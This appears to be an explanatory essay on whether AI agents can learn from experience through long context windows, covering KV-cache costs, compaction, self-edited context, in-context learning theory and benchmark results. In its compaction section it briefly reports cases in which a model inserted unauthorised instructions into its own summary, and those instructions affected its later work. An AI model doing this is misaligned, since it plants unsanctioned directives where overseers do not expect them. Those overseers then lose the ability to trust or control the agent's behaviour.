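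When the researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers support Amodei's claim about economic value. If the models behind these agents are frozen, as deployed models normally are, then a system can be worth a good part of a research team without learning on the job.

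New models and better harnesses could explain the rise from March to October, so it is not evidence that the agents learned from experience. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. The figures also don't compare an agent's first week on a project with its tenth. Even the longest tasks in these two groups take about a working day, whereas Patel's editors improved over months.

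Success also varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The low rate is a problem for a simple version of the codebase argument, because code for running models is as much a written record as any other code. The agents may have lacked unwritten knowledge about OpenAI's systems, or the work may just have been too hard for them.

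Ramez Naam, a technology writer, sees a wider gap between tests and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of task that benchmarks suggest models can complete 80% of the time with the length that OpenAI and Google report from their own offices. The benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. Part of the gap presumably comes from models lacking the local knowledge that Patel's editors pick up, but vague instructions and impossible requests would widen it too.

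People still often intervene when tasks are long. In an earlier OpenAI report covering January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Each intervention could have taught the agent something about how OpenAI works. The number of times researchers had to repeat a correction would be better evidence about Patel's complaint than the success rates are.

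## How much experience fits in a context window?

Amodei's remedy is a longer context. We can calculate how many tokens a video editor's first six months would take up, and how much memory a server would need to hold them. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, worked out the number of tokens.

### From screenshots to a year of text

Epoch AI began with a recording of everything on a worker's screen. At 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots a second, a million-token window is full after

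1,000,000 / (250 × 2) = 2,000 seconds,

which is little more than half an hour. Ten million tokens would hold between five and six hours, and ten billion about eight months. That last figure assumes a screen that runs day and night. For someone who works eight hours a day, ten billion tokens would last nearly 700 working days.

The figure of 250 tokens per screenshot is realistic. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a rate of 258 tokens per image for one real-time service, although a screen full of small print may need more. Two screenshots a second seems excessive for office work, where a screen may not change for minutes, but even one every ten seconds would fill the window in about 11 hours.

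Text is far more compact. Epoch AI assumed that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, equivalent to about three research papers. It also counted thinking, on the assumption that people think as fast as they talk. Six hours at 125 words a minute is 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. The total of 90,000 rounds up to 100,000 tokens a day, and so to roughly 35 million a year. A million tokens would then last ten days. (The yearly figure includes weekends. With 240 working days it would be 24 million.)

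A smaller record of 30,000 tokens a day comes to 15 million tokens over 500 days. It is smaller mainly because it leaves out thinking, since Epoch AI allowed 30,000 tokens a day for reading alone. But an editor's unspoken reasons for a cut are part of what Patel wanted a model to learn.

Patel's editor would work about 125 days in six months. Recording that work would take 12.5 million tokens at the higher rate and just under 4 million at the lower one, both too many for a million-token window. A text record also leaves out most of what a video editor works with. At Google's rate of 25 tokens a second, an hour of audio takes 90,000 tokens. A transcript of the same hour might take 10,000 but would lose the speaker's tone and timing.

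Token counts also depend on how a model divides up text. According to Anthropic, a million tokens holds about 555,000 words on its current models, compared with 750,000 on earlier ones. The same day of reading and thinking would take about 120,000 tokens on the current models instead of 90,000.

### What the server has to store

A long context is expensive because of attention, the operation through which earlier tokens affect the current one. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In the standard design, every layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a score. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and then averages the values in those proportions. For token t, the result is

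oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢvᵢ, with aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d),

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and both sums run over tokens 1 to t. When the assistant is about to write an invoice date, the words "day-first" in Monday's remark should get a high score, so their values contribute a lot to the result.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. Later text can't change them, so the server computes them once and stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, known as heads, which can respond to different relationships between tokens. The storage needed is therefore

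bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, this gives

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

This is the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel quoted for Llama 3, counting 1,024 bytes to the kilobyte. A million tokens needs about 328 gigabytes of memory, though the text is only a few megabytes. The lean record of 15 million tokens needs 4.9 terabytes, and a full year of 35 million tokens needs 11.5. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 processors, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, so one worker's full year would fill most of it.

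The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision, less than half as much as the cache for one full million-token context. One copy of the weights can also serve many users at once, whereas each user's context needs its own cache.

### Why a longer context costs more than proportionally

The server also has to compute all those keys, values and scores. The second token has one predecessor, the third has two, and a context of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, give the figures for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Reading P tokens from scratch takes approximately

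48.7 × 10⁹ × P + 3.93 × 10⁵ × P²/2

arithmetic operations. The first term is work that the model does once for each token, and the second is attention. In a short context the first term dominates, but at about 250,000 tokens the two are equal, and beyond that attention costs more. Reading a million tokens takes about 36 times as much computation as reading 100,000. Reading 35 million takes nearly 1,000 times as much as reading one million.

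An agent makes this worse because it calls its model again after every tool result, with the whole context as input each time. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the input reaches 100,000 tokens on the hundredth turn, and the inputs for all hundred turns total about five million tokens.

Caching removes most of the repetition. The server keeps the keys and values from the previous turn and processes only what is new. In an example from Shao and colleagues, the server has already processed the first 18,000 tokens of a 20,000-token context, so caching avoids 87% of the turn's computation. But the server can reuse the cache only up to the first change, because every later key and value depends on the text before it. If something changes at the very start, that turn in the example takes 7.7 times as much computation.

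Even with a perfect cache, attention compares each new token with every stored key. Based on the Qwen figures, generating a token at the end of a million-token context takes about nine times as much arithmetic as in a very short one.

Sparse attention makes computation grow much more slowly with context length by comparing each new token with only some of the earlier ones, such as the most recent few thousand or those that a quick test selects. If the selection can include any earlier token, the server must still store all the keys and values. The selection can also miss the relevant passage, as a search can.

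Other designs replace the growing cache with a fixed-size state, a block of numbers that the layer updates with each token. The memory needed is the same after a million tokens as after a thousand, but the layer can no longer look up an exact earlier word, and new material gradually displaces old detail. Qwen3.6-27B combines the two approaches, with 48 layers that use a fixed-size state and 16 that use full attention. The full-attention layers have 4 key-value heads of size 256, so at 2 bytes per number the cache takes

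2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token.

That is a quarter of what it would be if all 64 layers used full attention. A million tokens take about 66 gigabytes, and a year's 35 million tokens take 2.3 terabytes. Memory still grows with every token, and the computation still includes a term that grows with the square of the number of tokens.

### Windows and prices in late 2026

The leading developers all offer a context window of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of this size for even the cheapest current Claude model. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra. CloudPrice's price-comparison page *google deep research max preview* lists 1.0 million for Google's Gemini 4 models.

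| Model | Context window (tokens) | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Surcharge for long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | None listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000, of which 922,000 can be input | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | Above 272,000 tokens, input costs double and output 1.5 times as much |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from 1 December | About 1,000,000 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | None listed |

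The GPT-6.2 surcharge comes from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. It matches OpenAI's September price list for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Google Cloud doubles the input price of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. Even when the price per token is flat, the developer's cost per token rises with context length in any model that has full-attention layers, because attention takes more compute.

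The low price of cached input makes a full window affordable for agents. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, reading from the cache costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. A hundred turns with a nearly full window would cost about $28 in input with caching and $800 without it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% in September.

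However, developers don't keep the cache for long. For its 5.1 models, Anthropic offered to store it for five minutes or, at a higher price, for an hour. TrustList gives 30 minutes or 12 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. An employee who fills Claude's window by Monday evening and returns on Tuesday morning therefore pays at least $8 for the model to reread Monday's work. At the same rates, a window holding a year's 35 million tokens would cost $280 to load and $7 for each later turn, though no one sells a window that large.

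In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a million-token window would have reached 30 million tokens within a year, nearly enough for the text-only record. The windows of commercial models have grown far more slowly. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million-token window when Epoch AI wrote. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* gives the same figure for its successor, and Gemini 4 has about the same. The window of OpenAI's leading model has grown 2.6-fold in a year, from 400,000 tokens in December 2025, according to LLM Stats' *GPT-5.2*, to about a million. Claude's has grown fivefold, from 200,000 in older models such as Opus 4.1 to a million.

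Most of the recent growth has thus come from other companies catching up with Google. Epoch AI said its conclusions would hold even if growth slowed to a fraction of its earlier pace. Context windows would reach 35 million tokens in a little over two years if they grew fivefold each year, and in nearly four years at OpenAI's recent rate. But the current leading models of all three companies are limited to about a million tokens, so context windows may no longer be growing at either rate.

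Cost seems to be a bigger obstacle to longer context windows than technical difficulty. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but, according to Epoch AI, held it back because it was so expensive to run. The usable window can also be smaller than the nominal one, since models can become incoherent well before it is full.

### Compaction

An agent that works for longer than its window allows must discard something. The usual method is compaction. In the version that Shao and colleagues used for comparison, modelled on OpenAI's Codex, the harness asks the model for a summary when the context reaches 75% of its limit. The harness then replaces everything except the system prompt and the original task with that summary, and the agent continues. This can happen many times in one run.

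Compaction would have to shrink a year of text by a factor of 35 to fit it into today's context windows, and the result would leave no room for new work. A year of screenshots taken twice a second would have to shrink by a factor of about 3,500, even if recorded only during working hours.

The model has to write the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. That is how the reason for Patel's optimisation got lost. The agent cannot recover a dropped detail unless the harness has saved the original. Each later compaction works from the previous summary, so losses and errors can build up.

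Shao and colleagues tested this with ContextBench, a set of simple tasks in which the only difficulty is managing the context. In one task, the model must keep a few lines word for word from a batch that also contains 140 lines of filler, then do the same for more batches. In another, it must update a 16-by-16 Sudoku board as a user sends moves. GPT-5.4 had a window of about 32,000 tokens and received up to 24 times that much input. Summaries omitted some of the required information and included fabricated details. In the Sudoku task, the model also had to rewrite the whole board whenever one square changed.

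Compaction can also add content. Shao and colleagues cite cases OpenAI observed in which a model put unauthorised instructions into its own summary, and these affected its later work.

Epoch AI accepts that text summaries lose much of the tacit knowledge in how someone does a job, but argues that larger windows would reduce the loss. A summary of several months could be much longer and more detailed, and a model could use idle time to review its recent experience and improve the summary. Developers might also train a compact set of keys and values to replace the original text. The first two suggestions depend on larger windows and on employers recording far more of what their staff do.

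### Letting the model edit its own context

The main proposal of Shao and colleagues is to let the model decide what to keep. A standard model only ever adds to its context. If cₜ is the context at turn t and f(cₜ) is what the model writes, the next context is

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ ⊕ f(cₜ),

where ⊕ means joining one text to the end of another. In a Context Language Model the output can determine the whole of the next context, cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ). In practice, the harness copies the context into a file and tells the model where it is. The model can edit the file with ordinary commands, and the edited version becomes its input on the next turn. This needs no new training, although training can improve the results.

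Models used this freedom in several ways. One model, which was coordinating other agents on a mathematical problem, kept a scoreboard of their progress and updated it 163 times. This kept its context between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. Another wrote a small function to shorten old search results and used it 37 times.

The BrowseComp-Plus benchmark has 830 difficult research questions, which an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. With a nominal context limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% when it edited its own context, and used 21.5% less computation than with Codex-style summaries. The paper's headline figure of 11.4% higher accuracy is relative, and the absolute gain was about six percentage points.

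Shao and colleagues used ten tasks from EdgeBench, in which agents spend up to 12 hours improving a piece of software and a program grades each version they submit. With context limited to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B scored 44.6 out of 100 with context editing and 42.3 with summaries, and editing took 59% less computation. Claude 4.6 Sonnet gained more from editing, scoring 51.0 with it and 42.3 with summaries.

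The difference in Qwen's scores disappeared when the context window was four times larger, at 128,000 tokens. Editing scored 47.3 and summaries 47.8, which is too close to separate on ten tasks, although editing still needed about a third less computation. Careful editing seems to improve results most when the context window is very small. Agents still needed some form of context management at the larger size. An agent with none stopped improving within the first two hours, while the others kept improving over all twelve.

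Models can also learn to manage their context. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B at first scored lower on BrowseComp-Plus with editing (28.8%) than with summaries (34.7%). After reinforcement learning with each method, the scores were almost equal (42.5% and 42.1%), and editing used 39% less computation. This gives some support to the idea in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that developers can train models to decide what is worth keeping. However, the model was keeping information for its own use within one task, which is easier than writing notes for a fresh copy that faces a different task.

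These experiments show that an agent can work for half a day in a window that holds a small fraction of what it reads, because it doesn't need to keep most of that text. A research agent can safely delete a search that found nothing, and an agent with a fixed goal and a score can usually tell which results to keep. An office assistant has a harder choice, because it doesn't know which remark about a supplier will affect an invoice months later.

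## Can a model learn something new from its context?

Text that fits in the window helps only if the model can use it. A model can apply a note that dates are written day first using mostly skills it already has. Working out a supplier's odd habits from fifty old invoices is harder, because no sentence in the invoices states them. Researchers have studied learning in context since GPT-3, first on toy problems small enough to analyse exactly and more recently on long documents containing invented knowledge.

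### Recognising a task or learning one

The most modest account of in-context learning is that the context only shows a model which familiar task to perform. For example, five film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled sixth, would show the model that the task is to classify reviews, but it would already know how to recognise praise. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels, and accuracy barely fell on many classification tasks. The examples apparently helped mostly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text.

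Recognition can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels consistently, so that praise was marked "negative". Large models tended to follow the swapped labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a model behaves as if it were inferring which of many possible tasks produced the examples:

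p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) × p(examples | task)

The first factor on the right is how likely training made the task, and the second is how well the task explains the examples. Suppose training has made month-first dates nine times as likely as day-first ones. The date 03/04/2026 fits both conventions, so the odds stay at nine to one. But 13/04/2026 is impossible in month-first order, so one date like this shows that the convention is day-first, barring a typing error. On this account, a model quickly picks up conventions that were common in its training text. It needs much more evidence to infer a task that training made very unlikely, and it can never infer one that training gave zero probability.

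### Gradient descent inside attention

A more ambitious account is that the model does something like training while it reads. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For a simple enough problem, attention can provably reproduce such a step exactly.

Take Amodei's example of house sizes and prices, and predict a price y from a size x as w·x, where w is a number to be learned. The error on the houses in the context is

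L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The predicted price for a new house of size x is then

w·x = Σᵢ (ηyᵢ)(xᵢ·x).

In attention, an earlier token's key times the current query determines how much its value counts. If the new size is the query, each earlier size is a key and η times each earlier price is a value, attention computes the sum above. (This is linear attention, a simplified version that uses the raw scores without converting them into proportions.)

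Suppose houses of size 1 and 2 cost 2 and 4, and the learning rate η is 0.2. The gradient step gives w = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so the predicted cost of a house of size 3 is 6. Attention gives the two earlier houses scores of 3 and 6 and values of 0.4 and 0.8, so its output is 3×0.4 + 6×0.8, which is also 6. The network's weights haven't changed, and w exists only implicitly, for as long as the examples are in the context.

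Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published this construction in 2023 and found that small models trained on regression problems learned to compute nearly the same thing. Additional layers can perform additional steps. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that small models could also match other standard regression methods, depending on how many layers the models had and how noisy the data were.

These results prove that attention can learn a new function from examples in a single pass, but not that large language models usually learn this way. The small models were trained only on clean pairs of numbers, and the exact construction needs the simplified attention. When Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning in a 7-billion-parameter language model with gradient descent on the same examples, the two behaved differently. For instance, in-context learning was more sensitive to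 the order of the examples. One of the best-documented mechanisms in real language models is much simpler. Certain attention heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again.

The accounts also overlap, since a model could infer the general kind of task and then fit its details. Someone who wants to replace training with context needs to know how far a model can go beyond what training prepared it for, and the only way to find out is to test large models.

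### Finding a fact in a long text

The simplest test is to hide one sentence (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and ask the model about it. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models did best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or the end, and often missed it when it was in the middle. This effect, called "lost in the middle", still appears in many arguments against long contexts.

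Models still handled long contexts unevenly in 2025. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as reproducing repeated words. Chroma sells a database for retrieval, so it benefits from doubts about long contexts. In September, *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) chose five tests for a Stanford leaderboard, and recent models still had room to improve on many of them.

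By late 2026 the leading models made few mistakes on simple lookup. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, some as new as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The commercial models scored almost perfectly on recall with inputs of 512,000 tokens, and the best open-weight models scored above 90% at 128,000. With scores that high, a fact's position in the input can't make much difference on this kind of question.

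Lookup is harder when the context contains several near-matches, as when an assistant has to find "the Moreau invoice" among eight similar ones. In the MRCR v2 test, a long conversation includes similar requests, such as several for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of connections between points to piece together. According to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 in April 2026 on the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, which has eight similar requests. It scored 58.5 on a GraphWalks task that asks for every point leading directly to a given one, with more than 128,000 tokens of input.

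### Combining many facts

Yen and colleagues were mainly interested in two other abilities, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out how things stand after a series of changes. In one task, the context describes hundreds of swaps between cups, and the model must say where the balls ended up. Pattern learning means predicting a new case from many earlier ones, such as a chess player's next move from a record of that player's games.

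The commercial models that were nearly perfect at recall differed widely on these tasks. At 512,000 tokens they often did no better than naive guessing strategies at tracking cups, piles of coins or orders in a simulated market. Some models lost as much as 80% of their original score when the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

The decline in pattern learning is more surprising, because more examples should help. Scores sometimes rose at moderate lengths but fell at long ones. Many models barely beat the naive strategies on market forecasts, although markets are hard for anyone to predict. The chess task and the task of learning how a conference official ranks papers are closer to what Patel wanted from his editors. Both require inferring someone's taste from past choices, and a longer record of those choices can make a model worse at this.

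Some kinds of state are much easier to track than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems by how the state changes, and the firm's records include an example of each kind. A supplier's tax number is set once. Its address may change, but only the latest one matters. Its balance goes up and down, so every payment affects the total. If two suppliers swap delivery slots, the result depends on which slots they held before, which may depend on earlier swaps.

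The accompanying benchmark, StateBench, contains up to 64,000 changes. Leading commercial models did well when values were set once or replaced. When each change depended on existing values, they did much worse as the sequence grew, and they scored near zero on the hardest problems. In a murder mystery, an example from Ai2's *StateBench* (2026), a model should therefore have little trouble remembering that John gave Mary the knife, but might lose track of the knife if the guests kept trading possessions.

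The models' design partly explains this. A transformer, the standard kind of language model, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take in one pass. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed size can solve the hardest of these problems at every length in a single pass. Some designs with a fixed-size state could in principle solve them, but existing open models with such layers still failed on these problems.

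A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, but this takes tokens. Yen and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, even when the input was thirty times longer, and told models not to rely on code for state tracking. Reasoning models often used up their tokens before they finished. The scores therefore largely measure what a model can do without code or lengthy written working. An agent that could write a short program would track the cups perfectly, and one that kept a running table, like the scoreboard in Shao and colleagues' experiment, could follow many office records. Code helps less when the changes must first be found in emails, and it doesn't reveal what an editor likes.

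### New knowledge in CL-bench (context learning)

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench (context learning) to test whether models can use knowledge they didn't get from training. Experts wrote 500 contexts by inventing material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altering real material, such as a scientific definition, or drawing on very obscure or recent sources. When the material is altered, the model must follow the text even where it contradicts the model's training.

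The contexts contain everything a model needs, and the average input is only 10,400 tokens, so neither retrieval nor context window size should be the obstacle. Models also can't solve the tasks from what they already know. According to *ContextGuard* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the context.

Each of the 1,899 tasks has a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and a solution counts only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 judges the solutions. In one task, the context is the manual for a drone delivery system, and a user asks the model to use a command that doesn't exist to arrange an urgent delivery of hazardous goods. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its solution failed because its alternative plan left out a compulsory request for airspace and never filled in the drone's number or the destination.

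The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%. It solved more than 40% of the tasks about applying legal rules and regulations, but most models solved fewer than 15% of those involving new mathematical systems. The models averaged 11.8% on tasks that required them to find a law in experimental data or reason about a simulated environment. These tasks are the most like learning from experience, because the model has to work out the rule from observations in the context.

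All-or-nothing grading makes the models look worse than they are. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one requirement, and counting those as solved would raise its score to about 37%. All-or-nothing grading also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of met requirements, it would fail about 15% of perfect answers to tasks with 16 or 17 requirements. This grading still makes sense for tasks such as planning how to fly hazardous goods, where an incomplete plan is a failure however many of its details are right.

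When GPT-5.1 missed only one requirement, about three-quarters of the time it was a local rule about how to answer, such as a required label or check. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the instructions for an event log require the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever a number is skipped. A model might notice the gap and describe it correctly but omit the flag. Almost all such rules are in the context, but a user's request usually contains no hint of them. That may be why twelve existing methods, including several kinds of retrieval, improved the score by less than one percentage point or lowered it.

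Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the rules in the context before answering, then check its draft against the list and fix any errors. Its lists covered 94.4% of the graded rules, so it could evidently find them when asked. The model's score rose to 28.14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports a similar benefit from having a model turn the context into written skills before starting work. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* includes a score for a later model, MiniMax M3.

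| Model and method | Tasks solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 23.7% | Dou and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | Dou and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 18.1% | Dou and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | Dou and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | *From Context to Skills* |
| GPT-4.1 with written skills | 16.5% | *From Context to Skills* |
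| MiniMax M3 | 20.5% | LLM Stats |
| GPT-5.1, rules listed and checked | 28.1% | Zhong and colleagues |

None of these scores is for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or a Gemini 4 model, which may do considerably better.

Everyday records are no easier for models to learn from than expert manuals. *CL-bench Life* (2026) applies the same strict grading to 405 tasks based on records such as group chats, personal notes and bank statements. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3%, and ten models averaged 13.8%. In one workplace channel, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the person who had set up the channel for the senior figure and treated the real decision-maker as her subordinate. An assistant that makes this mistake could follow the wrong person's instructions about invoices.

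Length seems to be only part of the problem. Every model that Dou and colleagues tested for the effect of length did worse as the input grew. But in *CL-bench Life*, models with reasoning switched on showed no consistent decline, and GPT-5.4 did best on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens. About 80% of its failures involved misusing information in the context, which a larger window won't fix, and 36% involved overlooking some of it (a single answer can do both).

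### Patterns that a model encodes but doesn't use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to find out whether such failures happen because models don't learn a pattern or because they learn it but don't use it.

They placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on an invisible grid (or along a line) and gave the model a long sequence of words produced by wandering from neighbour to neighbour. The sequence gives familiar words a new meaning, namely a position. As the model reads, its internal representations of the words, which are long lists of numbers, start to reflect the grid. One way to measure this is

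E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average representation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low E means that neighbouring words have similar representations. In four open-weight models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, E generally fell as the sequence went on.

The models could usually continue the sequence with a valid neighbour. But they struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, even though their representations reflected the grid just as well as before. Only a few formatting tokens and the start of the reply separated the sequence from the answer.

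In the main test, adaptive world modelling, the model must apply the grid to a new problem. After the sequence, the model sees several pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "go two steps down". If one column of the grid reads lamp, river, coat, seven, the rule turns "lamp" into "coat", although the two words were never neighbours in the sequence. The model then gets a new word and must supply its partner. It can only do this reliably by using the grid.

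On the 16-word grid, the open models reached about 40% accuracy for rules of one or two steps, which is not far above what guessing would achieve. Guessing any observed neighbour gives 33% on the one-step rule. On the two-step rule, the six example pairs and the question use thirteen of the words, so choosing at random among the other three would also be right a third of the time. When Lepori and colleagues gave the models each word's coordinates, accuracy was typically much higher, and some models exceeded 75%. So these models can learn the rule from examples, but they mostly can't apply it to a grid they have had to infer. Their representations of the words also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the original sequence.

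The closed models in the study were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which can reason in words before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. They could also usually recognise that a sequence came from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, though the test didn't check whether they had put each word in the right place. Extra reasoning didn't consistently help. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do worse with less reasoning, but Flash sometimes did much better with none.

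All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the puzzle is artificial. But the results agree with those of Zhong and colleagues on realistic documents, where models also did better once the relevant structure was written out. This suggests notes could help, since a note can contain a rule that a model would otherwise have to work out from raw experience. However, someone, or an earlier run of the model, first has to discover the rule and write it down.

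Of the three abilities, models are reliable only at finding a clearly stated fact. They combine facts reliably when the latest entry gives the answer or they can compute it with code, but not when they must follow a long chain of dependent changes unaided. They can also learn new rules. Given the text of an invented legal system, they solve tasks that they would almost always fail without it, but they often miss or misapply part of what they read. The newest models may be better at this. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game.

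## How does learning in context differ from updating weights?

A model can often use a sentence in its context more flexibly than the same sentence learned through fine-tuning. The best-known example comes from *The Reversal Curse* (2024), in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama 1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then failed to answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" and gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Models could answer when the statement was in their context.

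A similar gap appears for facts learned in pre-training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

Training on a sentence makes each word more likely given the words before it. If the sentence names "Uriah Hawthorne" before "Abyssal Melodies", then "Abyssal Melodies" becomes more likely after "Uriah Hawthorne", but the sentence does not train the model to produce "Uriah Hawthorne" after "Abyssal Melodies". When the sentence is in the context and a question follows it, the model can attend to both names, regardless of which came first.

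### The same facts in context or in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two ways of learning. They took facts that no model could know from its training and either put them in the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, or fine-tuned the model on them. They then checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

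The first dataset, from Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the model one of these celebrities' descriptions and four names to choose from. The model was almost perfect with the dataset in context but scored close to zero after plain fine-tuning, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred the name of a celebrity whose description had come first in the training data, whatever description it was given.

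The advantage of context was smaller on nonsense comparisons. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words may partly explain the smaller advantage, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the in-context score considerably.

Another test used syllogisms. The model had to pick which of six statements about troff and yomp follows from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because simple word association sometimes gives the right answer, but learning in context did much better.

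The most realistic dataset used 110 real categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The facts were spread over 2,200 short articles, so to work out that gruds are rony, the model might have to combine a sentence about gruds with one about abmes from a different article.

Context still did moderately better on this dataset. With fine-tuning alone, the model even got some reversals right, probably because related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has two reasons to associate eagles with birds. In the hardest test, the training data stated only which larger category a category belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else about it. Context was barely better than fine-tuning on that test.

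The comparison isn't perfectly even, because on the largest datasets the in-context model's prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents. This was done because the documents repeated one another and very long contexts caused interference. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with in-context learning than with plain fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms. The advantage of learning in context therefore depends on how well the model uses its context.

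### Training on inferences made in context

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by using what a model can do in context. They prompted the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and asked it to infer what followed from each document combined with the others. Then they fine-tuned on the original data plus these inferences.

On the celebrity dataset, this raised the performance of fine-tuning from near zero to about the level of in-context learning. On the syllogisms and many of the tests with nonsense categories, it did better than either in-context learning or plain fine-tuning.

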